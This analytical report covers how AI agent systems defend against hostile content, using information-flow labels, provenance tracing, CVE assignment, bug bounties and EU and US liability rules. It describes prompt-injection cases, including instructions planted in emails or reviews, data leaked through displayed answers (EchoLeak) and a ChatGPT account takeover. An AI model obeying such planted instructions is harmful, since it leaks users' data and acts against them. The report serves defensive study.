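GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting for deployers of automated agents on GitHub. With `min-integrity: approved`, an agent works only with content from people who have an explicit relationship to the project. An administrator can choose this setting without writing a filter.

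### Labels that travel with the data

The most complete examples come from information-flow control, the technique behind Microsoft's FIDES. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. The tool labels its data, the host carries the labels along as the agent works, and a separate program checks them before each action. One label records integrity, meaning whether a stranger could have influenced the data. The other records confidentiality, meaning who may see it. Microsoft's prototype puts the labels in a metadata field that MCP already has:

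```json
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" }
  }
}
```

The `$` stands for the whole message, and a developer can add different labels for individual parts. Older host applications can ignore the field.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked Alex a question. The agent reads both messages. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so only Alex may read a text based on both. The agent can't send its reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply without asking.

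GitHub's tool server now supplies such labels if the host's developer turns them on. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev shows that assigning them requires judgement. Files in a public repository count as untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them, while files in a private one count as trusted. A list of a project's collaborators is trusted but always private. The server attaches the labels, but a separate service has to enforce them.

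Two descriptions of this server disagree. According to Microsoft, issues (the reports and requests that users post) are trusted if they come from a private repository, but according to pkg.go.dev they are always untrusted, because an attacker might control their contents. The difference may come from a change between versions. A host that relied on Microsoft's description would treat some text as safer than the server's developers now do.

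The original design also left a gap where content reaches the screen. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that FIDES, given suitable policies, stopped every prompt injection attack in a standard set of tests. But the paper treats replies to the user as harmless, so FIDES checked its policies before tool calls and not before displaying an answer. In EchoLeak, displaying the answer sent the data out. The paper mentions that a developer can add a check before display, and Microsoft now suggests treating a displayed link to any unapproved site as a public channel. *SPA* (2026), a later design for agents that keep information between requests, checks every displayed item against a policy, just as it checks a tool's input.

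### What a model does to a label

Labels become less precise when text passes through a model, because the answer does not show which words came from which email. Costa and colleagues therefore give the entire answer the combined labels of everything the model read. If the customer asks for a summary of four colleagues' notes and a stranger's newsletter, the whole summary is labelled untrusted.

A host that knows only that an answer is untrusted can still make some decisions, such as refusing to load its remote images. It would also need to know who supplied the images to let the reader trust those from one sender and block the rest, as Open-Xchange does for ordinary mail.

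Combined labels also accumulate. After an hour of reading mail, an assistant may hold so much private and untrusted text that its policies forbid almost every useful action. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how far different agent system designs could avoid this loss. The size of the system and how it distributed its tools made a large difference, but no design prevented the loss completely. The researchers conclude that such systems also need a controlled way to remove labels.

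FIDES uses a second model, which has no tools, to read an email from a stranger and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no to whether a parcel has shipped. The answer is still untrusted, and a hostile email could make it wrong, but it can't contain a script or a web address. A policy may therefore accept it where it would reject a free-text summary. In effect, the answer is a typed safe value that has passed through a model. This method can't help with a request to summarise the email, because the reader then wants the sender's words.

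Other researchers try to recover the origin afterwards. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a program called NeuroTaint that examines an agent's logs and looks for signs that outside content reached a sensitive action. They tested it on 400 scenarios, in half of which such content did get through or influence the action:

| How the content reached the action | Cases | Detected by NeuroTaint |
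|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 |
| Reworded text | 85 | 75 |
| Fragments spread across the result | 15 | 15 |
| Influence on the agent's choice, without visible text | 40 | 37 |

NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. Cai and colleagues compared it with a version of FIDES, which found 54% of the flows and raised 106 false alarms. That comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Forty of its 92 misses came from four software frameworks in which it flagged nothing, which may reflect how the researchers connected it. FIDES is also meant to stop an action in advance, whereas NeuroTaint works after the agent has finished. The same team designed both NeuroTaint and the test. The results still suggest that copied text is fairly easy to trace but that some of it can no longer be traced once it is reworded, which is a problem for an assistant whose main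 job is to summarise.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that asking a model where its answer came from often gives the wrong source, as do simple comparisons of meaning. It proposes searching for a small part of the input that is enough for the model to give the same answer. This search could show a user which email supports a summary, but it requires extra calls to the model. *GIF* (2026) instead measures how strongly each passage of the input affects the output. Both methods could eventually give a host finer labels, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists carrying labels through a model as an open problem.

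### Contracts between strangers

Nobody enforces these contracts. The developer of a tool server may never have heard of the host that connects to it, and a dishonest developer can label hostile text as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, explicitly assumes that the tools are trustworthy, as earlier systems of this kind did. Their guarantees therefore don't cover a malicious server.

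Carelessness may be more common than malice. Search Engine Journal points out that WebMCP makes the tool's author responsible for labelling, and that on most teams the author will be a web developer or marketer who doesn't read security documents.

MCP's maintainers faced the same objection when they introduced annotations, short hints about what a tool does. One of the protocol's creators asked what use a host could make of a hint it couldn't trust. The compromise, described in a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is that hosts must treat every hint as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust, and should assume the worst if a hint is missing. Five proposals for new hints were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. According to the post, anything that has to be guaranteed should be enforced through sandboxing or network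 controls.

The best reply to the objection follows from this compromise. A host can accept a label that makes it more careful, whoever wrote it. If a server falsely marks its text as untrusted, the user loses some pictures or has to confirm an extra action. Only labels that relax a rule, such as "trusted" or "already filtered", require confidence in the server, and the host can accept those from a short list of known developers. For other servers, the host can assign a cautious label itself. Microsoft suggests marking results as untrusted if the tool reaches outside sources, and as private if the user had to log in.

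This reply protects the user from a server that sends false labels, but it weakens the case for sharing the duty. With an unknown server, the host and the renderer must do all the work they would have done without a contract. The labels save work only between parties that already trust each other.

The tool's developer also can't see whether a host acts on their labels. Model Context Protocol reports that hosts vary in how strictly they apply even the cautious defaults. Each party's task should therefore be useful even if the other parties do nothing. For example, a mail server should leave out an untrusted script as well as label it, because the label protects nobody if the host ignores it.

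## Who is held to account when it fails

When unsafe content gets past everyone, asking whose fault it was combines three questions: who could have prevented the harm, who has to change code, and who pays. The takeover of ChatGPT accounts in October 2026 shows how much the answers can differ. MathLive's maintainers, OpenAI and Google could each have prevented it, but OpenAI was the one that changed its code. According to Willison, OpenAI also paid the researchers a $5,000 reward, which would not have compensated a customer whose conversations had been stolen.

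Suppose a company sells a mail tool that returns the original HTML of each message, and another company's host application inserts that HTML directly into its own page. A script in a stranger's message runs there, copies the customer's messages and deletes their photographs. The tool's developer could have removed the script, and the host's developer could have filtered or isolated the message. Which developer is held to account depends on whether one looks at vulnerability records, bounty rules or the law.

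### Which product gets the number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known security flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Numbering authorities, many of which make the affected products, assign these numbers. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require each flaw's record to name at least one affected product. Customers use the record to see whose product needs repair, though it is not a legal finding of fault.

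The CVE Program's current *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, in force since 25 August 2026, give the authority closest to the product, often its maker, the first chance to assign a CVE number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a body higher up in the program decides, so a company that judges its own product first doesn't always make the final decision.

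One rule that bears directly on tools and hosts covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. If the other product can be used securely, each vulnerable application gets its own vulnerability number. Otherwise, one number covers the whole problem.

The host in the example could have displayed the email safely, so the host would receive the CVE number. A second host with the same mistake would receive its own. A similar real case is AliasVault, a password manager that also receives email for its users. Its web client showed incoming HTML in a frame that did not separate the message from the application, and the March 2026 record in CIRCL's database names that client as the affected product. Drupal's chatbot module also received its own number, CVE-2026-84911, although the dangerous text would have come from a model.

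A vulnerability in the tool could still be assigned a CVE number. If the documentation promised filtered HTML and the filter failed, the failure would violate the tool's own security policy, and the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability includes such violations. An insecure default setting can also count, especially if it is surprising or poorly documented. But the 2026 rules let numbering authorities excuse a default that is consistently documented and widely known, an exception the 2024 edition did not spell out. A clear warning that the tool returns unfiltered HTML would therefore prevent some accidents and shift blame for the rest away from the tool's developer.

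Model developers rarely appear in these records. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model with a database that runs a hostile query. The database works as designed, and the application should not have passed the query on. NVIDIA, which itself develops models, allows one possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE program, record a working group's similar view that most problems arise in applications of AI models and not in the models.

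This fits a script in an email well, since the host can block the script whichever model it uses. NVIDIA goes further and argues that susceptibility to hostile input belongs to models as a class, so customers would learn nothing useful from a CVE number for one model. But in the TicketOracle trials, the planted review still worked against Llama under the stricter prompt, and against no other model. Customers choosing a model would want to know that, even if it doesn't belong in a CVE record.

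### A category that analysts should avoid

A vulnerability record usually names both the product and the type of mistake, which is taken from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that use a generative model and do not check its output well enough against their own security, content or privacy policy. Its example is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked the model's input but not its output, which led to cross-site scripting.

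Yet MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry for real flaws. It may still change the entry as researchers learn more, and it fears that people will misapply it, because the entry covers only validation and not every mistake with output. MITRE wants analysts to look for the underlying error first, and suggests these alternatives:

| What went wrong | Suggested category |
|---|---|
| An attacker added instructions to the model's input or output | CWE-77, command injection |
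| The application passed the model's output to a component that runs code | CWE-94, code injection |
| The application should have encoded or escaped the output | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping |

GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists only three records in the discouraged category, including one for GitHub Copilot and the programming tool Visual Studio Code. GCVE also describes one for Mattermost, a workplace chat program that had failed to restrict which sites a model could make its AI plugin contact. By comparison, CIRCL's *CWE-116* lists 705 records for improper encoding, and the category for cross-site scripting has more than 67,000.

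Three records may undercount the products that have mishandled a model's output. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, says that many reported AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes common in all kinds of software. Analysts who follow MITRE's advice will file those under the older categories. This directs attention to the code that needs repair, but makes it hard to count how often an attack came through a model.

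### Two disputes over whose flaw it was

markdown-it is a library that turns Markdown into HTML. Application developers can give it a function of their own that colours samples of code. If the function's result begins with the HTML tag for preformatted text, the library inserts it into the page unchanged.

The security company Fluid Attacks regarded this as cross-site scripting. Its *Markdown-it 14.1.0* objects that the library checks only how the colouring function's output starts and then trusts all of it. The company also issued the CVE, as a numbering authority, and rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10. The library's maintainers do not consider it a vulnerability. They have a good argument, because the colouring function is the application's code and is meant to return HTML. If the library encoded that output, readers would see the colouring tags. In Fluid Attacks' demonstration, the function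 returned its input without escaping anything.

Neither side prevailed. The US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-7969 Detail*, 2025) keeps the record but marks it "Disputed" and notes the maintainers' view. The maintainers have released no patch, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-7969*. Debian's *CVE-2025-7969* still lists the library as vulnerable in several Debian releases. An administrator who scans for known flaws will therefore keep finding one that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Since an application can use the library safely by supplying a carefully written function, the CVE rules seem to favour giving numbers to the applications that use it unsafely rather than to the library.

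The other dispute involved the same disagreement, but over commands rather than web pages. In MCP's STDIO connection mode, a host starts a tool server by running a command on its own machine. In April 2026, OX Security argued that this design let attackers run commands of their choice. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances and its description of the flaw as "critical" and "systemic". Anthropic, which created the protocol, called the behaviour "expected".

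Anthropic did not change the protocol. OX says that Anthropic left checking inputs to developers, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that the only word Anthropic put on record is "expected". More than ten CVEs rated high or critical were instead assigned to applications, including LiteLLM, LangFlow and Flowise.

That outcome is right under the CVE rules if there is a secure way to start a server, for example by accepting only commands from a fixed list. OX's complaint is that, in practice, a design that thousands of developers must each make safe will often stay unsafe. The rules don't take into account how likely developers are to find the secure way.

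Maintainers argue less when they have promised that their library is safe. HtmlSanitizer is meant to clean HTML, and its maintainers fixed the flaw with the `template` tag in version 9.0.892, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25543* (2026). MathLive's maintainers also accepted a vulnerability record, though for a different flaw from the one in ChatGPT. OSV's *CVE-2026-54705* (2026), published in July, lists a default `createHTML` function that returned its input unchanged as one of the causes. Three months later, Parameter's HTML entered ChatGPT's main page through a helper function of the same name. The July record would have given any OpenAI developer who read it a reason to check how the library handled HTML.

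### Policies that pass the duty on

Many developers of AI software state in advance what they will not take responsibility for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project publishes sample tool servers that programmers often copy. Its *Security Policy* describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and the maintainers do not accept vulnerability reports about them. An earlier version of the policy, from when Anthropic maintained the servers, ruled out bounties for flaws in them. The project does accept reports about its official development kits and the specification, but the policy also lists intentional behaviours that are not vulnerabilities, and attacks through STDIO are among the most common.

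Vault stores passwords and other secrets, and HashiCorp's MCP server lets a model work with it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes "concerns related to the underlying AI models" from the threats it considers. If a planted instruction causes the model to misuse what the tool returned, the host's developer has to deal with it. Google similarly leaves screening to whoever connects its Gmail server.

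Such exclusions are reasonable if the next developer reads them and can act on them. A warning about sample code helps a programmer about to copy it, but not a customer who later buys the finished product. An exclusion also defines only what the maintainers promise to repair, and a court need not accept it as a defence against a customer who has lost data.

### What bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules show which flaws a company accepts as its own. OpenAI's first programme, in 2023, covered the infrastructure around its models, including plugins and connections to other services. It excluded problems in the models themselves, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. SecurityWeek reported rewards from $200 to $20,000.

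OpenAI has since added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that conventional security programmes miss. It covers attacks in which text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information, so a model that follows instructions planted in an email can now be in scope. The attack has to work at least half the time. This requirement saves OpenAI's staff from investigating failures they can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that usually fails can still succeed if the attacker sends it to enough people.

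A researcher can sometimes avoid the threshold by reporting the display flaw separately, because a host that loads images from unknown sites does so every time, even if a model can only rarely be made to write an image link. The MCP sample servers contrast most sharply with OpenAI's rules, because a researcher could not earn anything there even for a flaw that always worked.

| Case or programme | What it covered | Reward |
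|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 programme | Infrastructure and plugins, not the models | $200 to $20,000 |
| ChatGPT account takeover, October 2026 | HTML escaping from a preview into the main page | $5,000 |
| MCP sample servers, earlier policy | Flaws in the samples | None |

Goyal reports that OpenAI gave the account takeover its P1 severity rating. Willison thought the $5,000 payment "a bit cheap" for so serious a flaw. That seems right, since the attack let a stranger act as the victim on the site. Uzonyi (2026) says in *URGENT* that OpenAI paid $2,000 for another ChatGPT report it rated P1, so the rating alone does not determine the payment. Payments for reports depend on a company's budget and rules as well as on the harm, so they are weak evidence of how much responsibility the company bears.

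### Who has to change code under European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security duties for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. National authorities enforce it mainly through orders and fines, so it does more to get products fixed than to compensate people harmed by them. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

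As of December 2026, most of the Act does not apply yet. Under the adopted text, the duty to report began on 11 September 2026, and the main security duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must already send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products sold before the Act.

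From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to take due care when they build other people's components, including open-source ones, into a product. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. Under these rules, a company in OpenAI's position could not just wait for a library's maintainers to fix a flaw. People who publish free software outside any business do not have a manufacturer's duties, so the companies that use it commercially have to do this work.

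In the mail example, responsibility depends largely on how the tool reached the host. If the host's maker shipped the two together, the tool is a component and the host's maker has to vet it. If the customer connected the tool later, the tool is harder to classify as part of the host. Each company would then have to answer for its own product. Both products should be secure by default, and a tool that outputs scripts and a host that runs them could both fail that requirement. The Act covers online services mainly where a product needs them to work, so an assistant that exists only as a website may fall outside it.

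### Who pays under European law

The new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, though they must show that a product was defective and caused their damage. It explicitly includes software, which the 1985 directive it replaces had left open to dispute. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

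Victims can claim against the maker of the finished product and against the maker of a defective component, if the component was added under the first maker's control. When both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and the companies divide the cost between themselves. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. Neither company can use a disclaimer in its terms to avoid a victim's claim. Free software supplied outside a business is exempt.

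If both products in the mail example went on sale in 2027, the customer would have a strong case against the host's maker, because people can reasonably expect a mail assistant not to run a stranger's script. The tool's maker would reply that the host's design caused the defect. A court also has to consider how a product will foreseeably interact with others connected to it. This counts against both makers, since a host's maker can foresee hostile email and a tool's maker can foresee a careless host. The law has not settled whether a host's maker controls a connection that the customer made through an open protocol.

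The type of damage matters even more. The directive covers the destruction of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes, so the customer could claim for the lost photographs unless a backup could restore them for free. It does not treat a loss of privacy as damage in itself. For the copied messages, the customer would have to rely on data protection law, which is aimed at organisations that handle personal data and would seldom apply to a library's developer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not cover the copying of companies' data, which EchoLeak and most of the other attacks on office assistants threatened.

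### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed shifting more liability to software makers, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Victims have to rely on state law, but software licences usually disclaim liability, and many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make false claims about security, which could include a vendor that advertises sanitised output but doesn't sanitise it.

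A case about a different kind of harm suggests how courts might treat suppliers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was liable.

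### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

Under a general rule in law and economics, liability for an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, as the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

The answer changes with what one counts. Imagine that removing scripts costs each tool developer €2,000 and that safe display costs each host developer €1,000:

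| Situation | Cost of fixing the tools | Cost of fixing the hosts | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, 50 hosts | €2,000 | €50,000 | The tool |
| 100 tools, 50 hosts | €200,000 | €50,000 | The hosts |
| One tool, 50 hosts that already need safe display for pages a model writes | €2,000 | Nothing extra | The hosts |

A court that looks at one accident will tend to see the situation in the first row, while a regulator looking at the whole market will see something closer to the other rows. For scripts, the last row is probably the most realistic, because a host has to display text from its model as well as from its tools. In that row, the rule makes the host responsible.

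The rule gives a less clear answer in other cases. In the ChatGPT case, MathLive's maintainers could have checked the sender in a few lines of code, perhaps more cheaply than OpenAI could have isolated the library. But they did not know that ChatGPT ran strangers' pages next to it. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the rule for this kind of problem, assigning liability to the party best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. OpenAI was that party because it knew about both features and could change either.

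Even the refined rule is hard to apply to deceptive links. The host can remove every outside link, the model's developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, and the customer can look before clicking. None of these is a complete remedy, and removing links mostly inconveniences customers who wanted to track a parcel. Nobody has reliable estimates of that inconvenience or of how far better training would reduce successful attacks. If the best protection combines all three measures, a rule that holds responsible only the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost will give the others too little reason to do their share.

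Companies can correct a bad allocation of responsibility by contract if negotiating is cheap. For example, a host developer buying a mail tool can demand filtered HTML and a promise to cover losses. But MCP lets a customer connect a tool and a host whose developers have never dealt with each other, so they have no contract that could correct the allocation.
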